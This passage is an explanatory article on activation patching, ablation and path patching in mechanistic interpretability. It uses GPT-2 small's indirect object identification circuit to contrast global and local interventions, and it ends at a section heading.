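# Activation patching and ablation in circuit analysis: global and local interventions on upstream and downstream components

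## Attention heads, circuits and what it means to intervene

Activation patching and ablation are methods for testing how a language model computes its answers. A researcher runs the model on a text, changes one of the values it computes along the way, lets the rest of the computation continue, and compares the new output with the original. Activation patching replaces the value with the corresponding value from a run on another text. Ablation removes the value or replaces it with an uninformative one. Both methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations of neural networks.

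Much of this work studies how one part of a model passes information to another. A researcher can change the first part's output, which can affect every later part, or change only the input to one chosen later part. In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) call the first a global intervention and the second a local intervention. Like many researchers testing related methods, they tested both on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", which the model should complete with "Mary".

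### The residual stream

The model in those tests is GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector of 768 numbers that encodes the token and its position in the text. The vectors then pass through 12 layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately.

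No component overwrites the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back on. The running total is the residual stream, and at any depth it is a plain sum:

stream at a token = initial vector + outputs of all earlier heads and MLPs at that token

Researchers say that a component "reads" from the stream when it takes a linear projection of it, and "writes" to the stream when it adds its output. These terms come from the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability articles. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's most probable next token.

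Before a component reads the stream, GPT-2 applies layer normalisation, which subtracts the vector's mean and divides by its overall size. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, for a fixed input this is nearly the same as rescaling everything in the stream by one factor. Most analyses therefore still treat the stream as a sum.

Because the residual stream is a sum, a head in layer 9 can read what a head in layer 3 wrote without any component in between passing it on. The earlier component is upstream, the later one is downstream, and the direct connection from the upstream component's output to the downstream component's input is an edge. A circuit is a subgraph of the model's components and edges that researchers think performs a particular task.

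### What an attention head computes

An attention head determines which tokens each token takes information from and what information it takes. The token that attends is called the destination, d, and a token it attends to is called a source, s. In GPT-2 small, the source can be any earlier token or the destination itself.

1. It multiplies the stream at d by one matrix to get a query, q(d), and the stream at s by another to get a key, k(s). Each has 64 numbers.
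2. The dot product q(d) · k(s) is the attention score for the pair.
3. The head divides the scores by 8, the square root of 64, and applies the softmax function across all the sources. This gives positive weights that add up to one.
4. A third matrix produces a value, v(s), for each source. The head sums the values according to the weights, and a fourth matrix turns the sum into a 768-number vector, which the head adds to the stream at d.

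Because of the softmax, attention weights depend only on the differences between scores. Scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and so do scores of 7, 6 and 5. An upstream component that raises every score by the same amount therefore leaves the weights unchanged.

Researchers label a head by its layer and its number within the layer, both counted from zero, so (9, 6) is head 6 of layer 9.

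### Why observation is not enough

Attention weights show where each head took its information from, but they may not explain the model's prediction. Early studies of transformers plotted these weights and found heads that seemed to link verbs to their objects or pronouns to names. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces how researchers gradually lost confidence in attention weights as explanations. In 2019, Jain and Wallace showed that drastically different attention patterns could yield the same prediction. The same year, Serrano and Smith found that deleting highly attended tokens often had little effect, while deleting tokens with low attention sometimes caused a complete failure.

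Inspecting what each head writes does not solve the problem either. A downstream head's query depends on 64 directions of the 768-dimensional residual stream, and an upstream head's output will almost always have a component along at least one of them. Franco and Crovella report that the great majority of upstream heads write something into the query or key directions of each downstream head. They also scored upstream heads by how much their full outputs contributed to the attention of two important late heads. Many scored high, and the heads identified in earlier experiments did not stand out. Some contributions cancel, and some raise all the attention scores equally, which leaves attention unchanged. Others affect the attention of a head whose output makes no difference to the answer.

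Recent work on larger models also finds that a model may not use all the information present in its activations. *COMPASS* (2026) notes that researchers can decode properties such as truthfulness from the activations of several heads, but finds that changing the activation alters the generated answer for very few of them. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025) selects heads without using their attention patterns. It first patches heads one at a time, then learns a sparse mask over all the heads to choose a set to patch together. Taken together, the selected heads did show the expected attention pattern, so attention patterns can suggest hypotheses, but testing those hypotheses requires changing values inside the model.

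### Clean runs, donor prompts and the logit difference

The standard notation for an intervention comes from causal inference. Let x be an internal value, such as the output of one head at one token. Then do(x = x') means running the model as usual, but setting x to x' at the point where the model computes it and recomputing everything that depends on it. This leaves everything upstream of x unchanged, whereas switching to a prompt on which x happens to equal x' would change much else too.

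The ordinary run on the prompt under study, with no change, is the clean run. If F(X) is a number that measures the model's performance on prompt X, the effect of the intervention is

F(X | do(x = x')) − F(X)

Franco and Crovella subtract the original performance from the performance after the intervention, so a negative result means that the intervention hurt performance. Barez and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so a positive score in their survey means that the component had been helping.

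In activation patching, x' comes from a second run on a different text, the donor prompt. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) gives a typical current procedure: the donor's stored output replaces the head's own at one position, and all other heads, positions and MLPs run unmodified. (Some authors call the donor the "source prompt", which has nothing to do with the source token in attention.)

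The donor determines which components the experiment can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which should be completed with "Rome". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the components that process the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the original sentence finds those that register the language. Neither experiment will detect components that behave the same on the original and donor prompts, for instance because both should be completed with a place, even if those components are essential to the model's answer.

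For the Mary and John sentence, the usual measure F is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A difference of 3.56 makes Mary about 35 times as probable as John. Heimersheim and Nanda trust this measure most. Components add to the stream, and the logit difference is close to a linear function of the stream, so the components' contributions to the difference approximately add up. This is not true of probabilities, because the same increase of 2 in a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Taking the difference also cancels the effect of components that raise both logits by making names in general more likely. However, a patch can improve the measure just by making the wrong answer less likely, which checking the two logits separately reveals.

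### The indirect object task and its circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) introduced indirect object identification (IOI) as a test of circuit analysis. Each prompt names two people and then repeats one of them as the giver of something. The correct continuation is the other name, the indirect object. The prompts fill 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of them, GPT-2 small ranked the correct name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56 between the two.

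A model can solve the task by listing the names, removing the one that occurs twice, and outputting the name that remains. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits, mostly using path patching, which restricts a change to chosen routes through the model. They found a circuit of 26 heads that carries out roughly this procedure.

| Class | Heads | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | (0, 1), (3, 0) | At the second "John", attend to the first and write where it stood |
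| Previous-token heads | (2, 2), (4, 11) | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction heads | (5, 5), (6, 9) | At the second "John", use that copy to detect the repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | (7, 3), (7, 9), (8, 6), (8, 10) | At the last token, attend to the second "John" and turn the name movers away from that name |
| Name movers | (9, 6), (9, 9), (10, 0) | At the last token, attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output |
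| Negative name movers | (10, 7), (11, 10) | Write against the name they attend to, which lowers the logit difference |
| Backup name movers | eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | Contribute little normally, and take over when the name movers are missing |

The table leaves out three heads with weaker or less regular attention patterns. The "S" in S-inhibition stands for the subject, the repeated name.

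When Wang and colleagues kept only this circuit and replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages, the model retained 87% of its logit difference. They did not intervene on the MLPs, so the circuit describes only the attention heads, operating with the rest of the model intact.

The backup name movers are an example of self-repair, a change in later components that partly offsets the effect of an ablation. Ablating all three name movers reduced GPT-2 small's logit difference by only 5%, so a component may have been contributing even if ablating it has little effect.

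### One activation patch, step by step

Wang and colleagues used patching, for example on the Mary and John sentence, to test the hypothesis that the S-inhibition heads pass information to the name movers about which name to avoid.

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and note the logit difference. The average over their prompts in this experiment was 3.55.
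2. Run it on a donor prompt in which Mary is the repeated name: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". Store the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads.
3. Run the clean prompt again. When the computation reaches those four heads, overwrite their outputs with the stored ones and recompute everything after them.
4. Compare the logit differences, still counted as Mary minus John.

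The average fell from 3.55 to −3.16. The model's output now favored John almost as strongly as it had favored Mary, although the input text was the same and the edit changed only 4 of the 144 heads.

This result alone does not show whether the four heads write the repeated name itself or the place where that name first occurred, because the donor changes both. Wang and colleagues used further donors to separate the two. The sentences below illustrate three of these donors, and the figures are averages over many prompts.

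| Donor prompt | What differs from the clean prompt | Logit difference after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| "When Mary and John …, Mary gave" | Repeated name and its first position | −3.16 |
| "When John and Mary …, John gave" | First position only | −0.99 |
| "When Alice and Bob …, Bob gave" | Repeated name only | 2.45 |

In the middle row, the right answer to the donor prompt is still "Mary", yet its S-inhibition outputs push the model towards "John". The repeated name comes first in the donor prompt, so these outputs steer the model away from the first name, which in the clean prompt is Mary. The heads mainly pass on the position of the repeated name, and to a lesser extent the name itself. Wang and colleagues could approximate the results of all six combinations they tried by giving position a weight of 2.31 and the name a weight of 0.99, with an average error of 7% of the original logit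 difference.

The patch shows that the output of these heads matters, and which information in it matters. It does not by itself show which downstream components use that information, since all of them had access to the altered values. Wang and colleagues also examined the name movers' attention after the patch and found that it had moved from the indirect object to the subject, as the hypothesis requires.

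### An old model as the shared test case

GPT-2 small is old and, with about 124 million parameters, tiny by present standards. It remains the shared test case because its IOI circuit is documented head by head, so researchers can check new methods against it. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), for example, scores its technique for finding backup components by whether it recovers the eight known backup name movers. The experiment needs so little compute that it can run without a graphics processor.

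The documented circuit, however, is an average over many prompts. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced IOI circuits one prompt at a time and found that in GPT-2 they depend heavily on the order of the two names. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, smaller changes of wording matter more. The same heads also may not have counterparts in other models. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, Wang and colleagues found that some heads with a direct effect on the output attended to neither name.

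Work from 2025 and 2026 extends path patching to models with about 9 billion parameters, and single-head patching to larger ones. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) used path patching to study how models learn from examples to give sums that are one too high, and found similar groups of heads in Gemma-2 9B, Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B and Llama-2 7B. The computation required is one reason researchers still use smaller models. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) describes causal patching as computationally intensive for Llama-3.1-70B and checks its findings on Gemma-2 2B instead. Patching single heads takes less computation than tracing paths between them, and *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) did it on Gemma-4-26B, where most heads had a negligible effect and a few accounted for nearly all of the total.

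## Changing what a component writes or what a later one reads

To test whether a particular name mover uses what the S-inhibition heads write, a researcher has to change only what that name mover reads.

### The two definitions

Take an upstream head with output o at token m, and a downstream head in a later layer with input i at the same token. Let h be a vector that a researcher wants to remove. Franco and Crovella define two ablations:

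global ablation: do(o = o − h)

local ablation: do(i = i − h)

Adding h instead of subtracting it gives global boosting, do(o = o + h), and local boosting, do(i = i + h). The head receives its input i after layer normalisation, so h needs rescaling before a local edit.

In these experiments, h is the signal, meaning the part of the upstream output that the downstream head uses, but the formulas work for any vector. If h equals o, global ablation sets the whole output to zero. If h equals o − o', where o' is the head's output on a donor prompt, the edit replaces o with o', which is an ordinary activation patch.

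Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same contrast as patching a component or patching the path between two components. Others call these node patching and edge patching, after diagrams that show components as nodes and their connections as edges. These terms do not correspond exactly to global and local edits. Franco and Crovella call both of their edits "single-edge interventions", since even in the global one they choose h for a particular downstream head. Node patching also usually replaces a component's whole output, while a global edit may remove only a signal. Apart from a small effect through normalisation, such an edit directly affects another head's query, key or value only if that head reads some of the same directions.

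### Which later computations each edit reaches

Consider the edge from (8, 6), an S-inhibition head, to (9, 9), a name mover, at the last token of the prompt, "to".

A global ablation proceeds as follows.

1. The model runs as usual until (8, 6) has computed its output, and the researcher subtracts h from it.
2. The model adds the outputs of all 12 heads in layer 8 to the stream together. As Wang and colleagues set out, heads in the same layer all read the stream as it stood before that addition, so the edit cannot affect the other 11.
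3. The MLP in layer 8 reads the changed stream at "to".
4. So do all 36 heads in layers 9 to 11, the three MLPs in those layers, and the final step that turns the vector into logits.

A local ablation of the same edge starts later.

1. The model runs as usual through layer 8. The stream that enters layer 9 still contains h.
2. The researcher subtracts h from the input of (9, 9) at "to". The other 11 heads in layer 9 receive their normal input.
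3. (9, 9) computes a different query, which gives different attention weights and a different output. The model adds that output to the stream.
4. The MLP in layer 9, the 24 heads in layers 10 and 11, the MLPs in those layers and the final step all read a stream that contains the changed output. They also still have access to h, because the output of (8, 6) is intact.

A local edit is therefore local only in where it enters the computation. When an edit changes what (9, 9) writes, for instance, its effect on the answer includes any resulting changes in the behavior of the name mover (10, 0) and the backup name movers. This effect differs from the direct effect of (9, 9), which excludes every route through another component.

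The choice of token also limits what an edit can affect. GPT-2 never passes information backwards, so an edit at token m leaves all earlier tokens unchanged. The model computes its answer from the final vector at the last token, "to", so a global edit there can change the logits even if no later component responds to it. An edit at "Mary" can affect the answer only through heads that carry information from "Mary" to later tokens.

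### Queries, keys and values

Franco and Crovella define a local edit on the head's whole input and do not say that they leave the value unchanged. The head computes its query, key and value from that input, so the edit as defined changes all three at token m.

The extra changes matter most when m is the source token. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether (9, 9) uses something an earlier head wrote at "Mary" to find that token. Subtracting h from the input of (9, 9) at "Mary" changes the key, which should lower the attention from "to" to "Mary". It may also change the value, the information the head copies once it attends. The researcher chose h from directions that the key uses, but the value matrix may read some of the same directions. If the logit of "Mary" then falls, the head may have attended less to the name, copied a distorted version of it, or both.

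This problem is smaller for an edit at the destination. No token comes after "to", so its key and value affect the prediction only through its attention to itself.

Editing the query or the key alone removes the ambiguity. The same group later moved in this direction with *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025), which looked for low-dimensional features with a provable causal relationship to attention patterns. Franco and colleagues then defined separate edits for the query and the key in the attention score, q(d) · k(s). Their destination edit subtracts h from the vector at d when the head computes the query, and leaves every key unchanged. Even in the score of d with itself, where the query and the key come from the same vector, only the query changes. Their source edit keeps the query and changes the keys by removing what an upstream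 component wrote in a given direction from every token that d could attend to. It covers all of these tokens because softmax makes them compete for attention.

Franco and colleagues judge both edits by whether the attention weight from d to s falls below a threshold. The calculation stops at the attention weights, so it leaves out the value and everything downstream. It can establish why a head attends to a token, but finding out whether that attention affects the answer requires running the model through to the logits.

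### Giving each head its own input

Ordinary implementations of GPT-2 make local edits awkward. All 12 heads in a layer read the same normalised vector, which the program computes only once, so changing it would alter the input to every head in the layer. The program also tends to add the heads' outputs together without computing each one as a separate 768-number vector.

Franco and Crovella used operations from TransformerLens, an open-source library for examining models of this kind. It places hooks throughout the model, where a researcher's code can read or replace a value during a run. The reference page for the library's main class, *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer*, lists a setting that computes each head's output separately, which allows global edits to a single head. In GPT-2 small this means 12 vectors per token in each layer, and according to the page, the setting can easily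 use up a graphics processor's memory. Other settings let the researcher edit each head's input, and there are separate hooks for each head's query, key and value. Because the query is a linear function of the head's input plus a constant, subtracting h from the input to the query has the same effect as subtracting h W_Q from the query itself, where W_Q is the head's query matrix.

Local edits require more runs than global ones. Testing every head in GPT-2 small globally takes 144 edits, while testing locally involves 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, before counting tokens or separating queries from keys. Each local run can be shorter, however, because the edit leaves everything before the downstream head unchanged. TransformerLens can start a run from a stored residual stream at a chosen layer. For an edit to (9, 9), the researcher can store the stream entering layer 9 once and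 recompute only the last three layers each time.

### Layer normalisation

The vector h comes from the residual stream, while i has already passed through layer normalisation, so a local edit has to convert one to the other's scale.

For a stream vector x, let μ(x) be the mean of its entries, and let σ(x) be the root mean square of the entries after subtracting that mean. Layer normalisation computes

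w × (x − μ(x)) / σ(x) + b

where w and b are vectors that the model learned in training, and the multiplication by w is entry by entry. The head then multiplies the result by a weight matrix, such as its query matrix, and adds a bias.

Since w and b are the same for every input, a researcher can fold them into that next step. This means multiplying each row of the weight matrix by the corresponding entry of w, and adding b times the original matrix to the bias. The model's outputs do not change, but the head's input becomes simply

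i = (x − μ(x)) / σ(x)

TransformerLens does this by default when it loads a model. It also subtracts the mean from the weights that write to the stream. This again leaves the outputs unchanged, because every later component would subtract the mean anyway.

The division by σ(x) remains. It cannot be folded into fixed weights, because σ(x) depends on the text and differs from token to token. TransformerLens provides a hook from which a researcher can read this scale factor. Before a local edit, Franco and Crovella centre and scale h, which gives

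ĥ = (h − μ(h)) / σ(x)

and they subtract ĥ from i. If σ(x) is the factor from the clean run, ĥ is exactly what h contributed to the head's input, provided that no component altered h along the way. If the researcher forgot this step and σ(x) were 5, the edit would be five times too large.

A global edit needs no such conversion, because the researcher subtracts h from the upstream output before any later normalisation. But every later component that reads the stream at that token then divides by σ(x − h) instead of σ(x), which also rescales everything else in the stream.

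A stream with only four entries makes the difference visible. Let x = (3, −1, −1, −1) and h = (1, −1, 0, 0). The downstream head then receives

clean run: (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58)

global ablation: (1.63, 0, −0.82, −0.82)

local ablation: (1.15, 0, −0.58, −0.58)

The last two entries of h are zero, so the local edit doesn't change those entries of the input. The global edit makes them 41% larger, because removing h shortens the vector and normalisation then scales up what remains. The effect is usually much smaller in a real model. In Franco and Crovella's experiments on single edges, the length of the vector typically changed by less than 1%. Removing a head's entire output can change the length more.

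What to subtract therefore depends on where in the program the researcher makes the edit:

| Place of the edit | Vector to subtract | Which components' normalisation changes |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream head's output | h | Every later component that reads the stream |
| One head's own copy of the stream, before normalisation | h | Only that head |
| One head's input, after normalisation | ĥ | None directly |
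| One head's query | ĥ W_Q | None directly |

The third row is Franco and Crovella's local edit. Normalisation can still change later in the model, because the downstream head now writes a different output. The second row is also local, but its numbers differ slightly because the head recomputes σ from the edited copy. This difference alone may lead two researchers who both report a local ablation of the same edge to get slightly different results.

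### Why either edit can have the larger effect

It might seem that a global edit must always have the larger effect, since it reaches more of the model. A small example with ordinary numbers shows why this is wrong. Component A writes a = 2. Component B reads it and writes 2a. Component C also reads it and writes ka, where k is a number that can be positive or negative. The output is

0.5a + B + C

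The first term is the part of A's output that goes directly to the answer. Global ablation sets a to zero everywhere it is read, while local ablation sets it to zero only in B's input, which removes the 4 that B would have written.

| k | Clean output | Change after global ablation of A | Change after local ablation at B's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | −7 | −4 |
| −1 | 3 | −3 | −4 |

When k = 1, C pushes the output in the same direction as B, and the global edit removes both contributions. When k = −1, C pushes the output in the opposite direction, so removing both contributions lowers the output by less than removing the signal from B alone.

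For any k, the global change is −(5 + 2k) and the local change is −4. The gap, −(1 + 2k), is the part of A's effect that does not pass through B, with 1 coming from the direct term and 2k from C. A gap is therefore evidence that something other than B reads the same signal, but the absence of a gap does not prove that B is the only reader. At k = −0.5, the direct term and C cancel, so both edits change the output by −4. At k = −2.5, global ablation does not change the output, although B and C both depend heavily on A.

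A global result alone also cannot show how the signal travels. If B wrote 3.5a and nothing else used A's output, global ablation would still change the output by −7, as in the first row of the table, but local ablation at B would change it by −7 instead of −4. Heimersheim and Nanda draw a similar distinction between mediation, in which a component affects the output only through another one, and amplification, in which it affects the output directly while another component reads the same signal and strengthens or weakens it. Ordinary patching of whole components gives the same result for both arrangements.

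Because everything in this example is linear, boosting the signal with k = 1 has exactly the opposite effect of ablating it. Adding a second copy of the signal globally raises the output by 7, and adding it at B's input raises the output by 4. In a transformer, softmax and normalisation break this symmetry.

Franco and Crovella explain their results in similar terms. Where a global edit had the larger effect, they suggest that several paths in the model shared the signal. Where a local edit had the larger effect, they suspect that other components had modified the signal downstream. A local edit can have the larger effect even without an opposing reader such as C. Suppose that a component between A and B erases half of what A wrote by adding −0.5a to the stream. B now reads 1 instead of 2, and writes 2. Global ablation removes both the signal and the erasure, so B reads 0 and writes 0. Local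 ablation subtracts the original 2 from an input that contains only 1 of it, so B reads −1 and writes −2. B's output falls by 4 instead of 2 because the local edit has reversed the signal instead of removing it. Comparing h with what arrives at the downstream head, in the directions that the head uses, can reveal this problem.

Components after B can also distort a local result. Suppose that in the original example, without the erasing component, C reads both A and B and writes a − 0.5B. In the clean run, B writes 4 and C writes 0, so the output is 5. After local ablation at B's input, B writes 0 and C writes 2, so the output is 3. The output falls by only 2, even though B had been contributing 4 directly, because C made up for half of the loss. To measure B's direct contribution, the researcher would also have to hold C at its original value while B changes.

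## Restricting a change to chosen routes

A local edit removes a known vector from one head's input, but researchers often have not identified that vector yet. They know that two heads affect the answer and want to find out whether the earlier one passes information to the later one. They can change the earlier head's whole output and see how the later head responds, but components in between may also respond and pass on the change. The result then depends on which of those components the researchers allow to respond.

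### Why ordinary patching can hide an edge

Freezing or clamping a component means holding its output at its clean-run value while something upstream changes. Suppose A outputs a = 2, C reads a and outputs the same value, c = 2, and B reads both and outputs 2a + c. In the clean run, B outputs 6. If the researcher sets A's output to zero and freezes C, c stays at 2 and B outputs 2, a change of −4. If C is not frozen, c also falls to 0 and B outputs 0, a change of −6. The direct edge from A to B therefore accounts for −4 of the change, and the route through C accounts for the other −2.

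Ordinary patching and ablation freeze nothing, so they give only the combined effect through all routes. The table shows how removing A's output affects B in four differently wired models. In each model, B's output alone determines the answer.

| What B writes | B in the clean run | Change with C frozen | Change with C free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a + C | 6 | −4 | −6 |
| 3C | 6 | 0 | −6 |
| 3a | 6 | −6 | −6 |
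| 2a − 2C | 0 | −4 | 0 |

When B writes 3C, there is no direct edge from A to B, and when B writes 3a, the direct edge is the only route. Ordinary ablation of A gives −6 in both cases, so it cannot show whether the edge exists. When B writes 2a − 2C, the two routes cancel, so ordinary ablation has no effect even though B reads A directly. Ablating A once with C frozen and once with C free distinguishes all four models.

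### Path patching, pass by pass

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate such routes in a real model. The method requires a clean prompt, a donor prompt, an attention head as the sender, and one or more receivers. A receiver can be the query, key or value input of another head, or the final state of the residual stream.

In one example, the sender is the S-inhibition head (7, 3) and the receiver is the query of the name mover (9, 9), both at the last token. Wang and colleagues used donor prompts with the same sentence structure but three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". No name occurs twice, so the sender's output on these prompts contains no information about which name to avoid.

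1. Run the donor prompt and store the output of (7, 3).
2. Run the clean prompt and store the outputs of all the heads.
3. Run the clean prompt again, replacing the output of (7, 3) with the one from the donor prompt and freezing every other head at its output from pass 2. Recompute the MLPs and layer normalisation as usual. Save the query that (9, 9) would compute from the resulting stream.
4. Run the clean prompt a last time, with (7, 3) back to normal. Replace only the query of (9, 9) with the saved one, recompute everything after it, and compare the logit difference with that of the clean run.

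Pass 3 measures how the sender changes the receiver, and pass 4 measures how much that change affects the answer. Wang and colleagues averaged the result over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

Pass 4 freezes nothing, so the measured effect includes the responses of later heads, as it does for a local edit. No later heads respond when the receiver is the final state of the stream, because only the last normalisation and the conversion to logits come after it. Wang and colleagues started with that receiver, testing every head as a sender, and then worked backwards, next using the name movers' queries as receivers. They skipped the values because these heads seemed simply to copy names, and the keys because "Mary" comes so early in the sentence that its key probably contains little about the task.

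With several receivers, pass 3 computes each receiver's new input while all the other heads stay frozen, including the other receivers. If the receivers are the queries of all three name movers, the saved query of (10, 0) does not reflect the change in (9, 9). But the late heads do influence each other, so Wang and colleagues used ordinary patching to compare the name and position information that the S-inhibition heads write.

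Path patching can also provide evidence that two heads work separately. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) examines how Pythia-1B classifies a new item when the examples in the prompt have misleading labels. Two heads, (10, 5) and (11, 2), pushed the model hardest towards the misleading answer. Path patching showed that only 1.6% of the effect passed from one to the other, so they probably contribute in parallel.

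### What counts as a direct effect

Pass 3 leaves four routes open from (7, 3) to (9, 9). The change can stay in the stream until (9, 9) reads it, or it can pass through the MLP in layer 7, the MLP in layer 8, or both in turn. The frozen heads block every route through the 12 heads in layer 8. Wang and colleagues therefore call an effect "direct" if it does not pass through another attention head, even if it passes through MLPs.

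If C in the example above were an MLP, this procedure would let its output change in response to the patch. When B writes 3C, path patching would find a "direct" effect of −6, although B does not read A's output. The MLPs also matter in practice. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still performed the IOI task well after they knocked out any single MLP except the first, but could not perform it after they knocked out all the MLPs above the first layer.

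Pass 3 also recomputes layer normalisation, so the saved query may shift slightly even if (9, 9) reads none of the directions in which the sender's output changed.

The alternative is to treat the MLPs as separate components and exclude routes through them as well. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* that the way researchers divide a model into parts determines which interactions count as direct. A coarse graph may contain only whole heads and MLPs, while a finer one may separate queries, keys and values, individual neurons, or token positions. An effect that is direct in a coarse graph may pass through several components in a finer one.

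Franco and Crovella's local edits fit the stricter meaning, because the change never reaches the MLPs between the two heads. A local ablation and a path patch between the same two heads can therefore give different results even if they remove the same information from the sender's output.

### Testing any set of routes

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to any set of routes from the input to the output. The procedure starts with a diagram of the computation. When several later parts use the same component's output, the procedure copies that component and everything upstream of it, so that each part has its own copy. The resulting diagram has one copy of the input for every route, and the researcher can feed each copy either the clean prompt or the donor.

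Take a model with two layers, f₀ and f₁, that each add their output to the stream. Its output is

x + f₀(x) + f₁(x + f₀(x))

After copying, this becomes

x₀ + f₀(x₁) + f₁(x₂ + f₀(x₃))

Each of the four inputs belongs to one route. To test whether f₁ uses what f₀ wrote, the researcher sets x₃ to the donor prompt and the other three inputs to the clean prompt. The output of f₀ still reaches the end of the model unchanged, and only the copy that f₁ reads changes.

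Information can pass through or around each layer, so the number of routes doubles with every layer. GPT-2 small has 24 attention and MLP layers in sequence, which gives 2²⁴ routes, almost 17 million, even without distinguishing heads or tokens. A hypothesis therefore specifies only the routes that matter, and the test feeds the same donor prompt to all the others at once.

Wang and colleagues changed a route that might matter and looked for a drop in performance. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues change all the routes that should not matter and check that the output stays the same. They score a hypothesis by the

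proportion explained = 1 − (average change with donor input on the unimportant routes) / (average change in the baseline)

The main experiment measures the change as the absolute difference in the model's next-token loss. Its baseline feeds donor text to every route through two chosen heads.

Those heads are the induction heads of a small model with two attention layers and no MLPs. An induction head completes repeated sequences. If "Nathan" occurred earlier and the text reaches "N" again, the head finds the token that followed the earlier "N" and makes that token more likely. In the simplest explanation, a first-layer head marks each token with the one before it, and the induction head uses this mark as a key. The routes in that explanation accounted for only 28% of the two heads' effect. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues raised this to 73.5% by adding routes through other first-layer heads,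 routes for matching up to three recent tokens, and routes by which one head could copy earlier words that tend to recur.

A high score shows that the chosen routes are sufficient on the tested prompts, but they may not be the only ones the model uses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a majority vote among identical voters. Any majority reproduces the outcome, so a hypothesis that ignores the other voters gets a perfect score.

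### Searching for a circuit edge by edge

Conmy and colleagues automated the search for a circuit with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the model's full graph and works from the output back towards the input. At each component, it takes one incoming edge at a time and replaces what the upstream component sends along it with the value from a donor prompt. It then measures how much the model's output distribution differs from the intact model's, using the KL divergence. If patching the edge increases the divergence by less than a chosen threshold, the edge stays patched for the rest of the search. Otherwise, ACDC restores it. ACDC therefore tests each edge with all the previously discarded edges still patched, and in one experiment the order of testing affected the result. On prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a later year, ACDC kept 68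 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier manual work had found. On the IOI task, it missed the negative name movers when it used the logit difference as its measure, because removing them improves that score.

Path patching can be automated too, but it is slow because the researcher has to repeat passes 3 and 4 for every sender, and again for each new set of receivers. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with coarse patches, such as the whole residual stream at one layer, and using path patching last.

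*APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of heads before running path patching. It scores heads by the sizes of their weights and how much their activations differ between clean and donor prompts, then combines the highest-scoring heads with those that a standard pruning method would keep. Path patching runs only on this smaller set, starting with the logits as the receiver. Any head whose effect is far enough above the average becomes a receiver in the next round. Across GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters, the selection step removed 56% of the search space on average. The whole procedure was 60% to 93% faster than path patching on all heads, and the circuits it found overlapped substantially with the original circuits.

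### Freezing only the attention weights

Path patching freezes whole heads, but *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) froze only their attention weights. In this method, called pattern-preserving ablation, the researcher runs the model once and stores all the attention weights, then runs it again with one head's output set to zero and every head using the stored weights. Later heads still copy different information if their values have changed, but they cannot attend to different tokens.

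Fixing the attention weights makes the result easier to interpret in a model without MLPs, because each head is then a linear function of its input. Apart from rescaling by layer normalisation, the logits are a sum of terms, one for each route through the heads, and the ablation subtracts exactly the terms whose routes include the ablated head. Olsson and colleagues concluded from such ablations that induction heads account for almost all in-context learning in small attention-only models. They use "in-context learning" to mean that later tokens in a text are easier to predict than earlier ones.

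They considered the evidence only suggestive for models with MLPs, where the terms no longer simply add together. Removing a head might disrupt an MLP neuron by shifting its input, even if the head had contributed nothing useful. Or an MLP might normally use two heads but work reasonably well with either one, so that removing just one has little effect.

Pattern-preserving ablation would also be a poor test of the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit. These heads change the name movers' queries, which affects which name the name movers attend to. If (8, 6) wrote nothing while (9, 9) kept its original attention weights, (9, 9) would still attend to "Mary". The same problem affects the heads further upstream. The duplicate-token heads pass information to the S-inhibition heads through values, which the method allows, but that information then affects the name movers through their queries,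 which the method blocks.

Recent experiments use the same separation to study why a patch works. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) shows that changing a token's state along a learned direction can increase how much the last token attends to it, even where replacing the whole state would not. Freezing the attention weights separates this effect from changes in the information the token passes on. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, patches either a head's attention or its values while holding the other fixed. Groups of four heads in these models share the same keys, so editing the keys would affect all four. The attention patch avoids this by changing one head's attention without changing the keys the other three use.

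### Clamping one component or none

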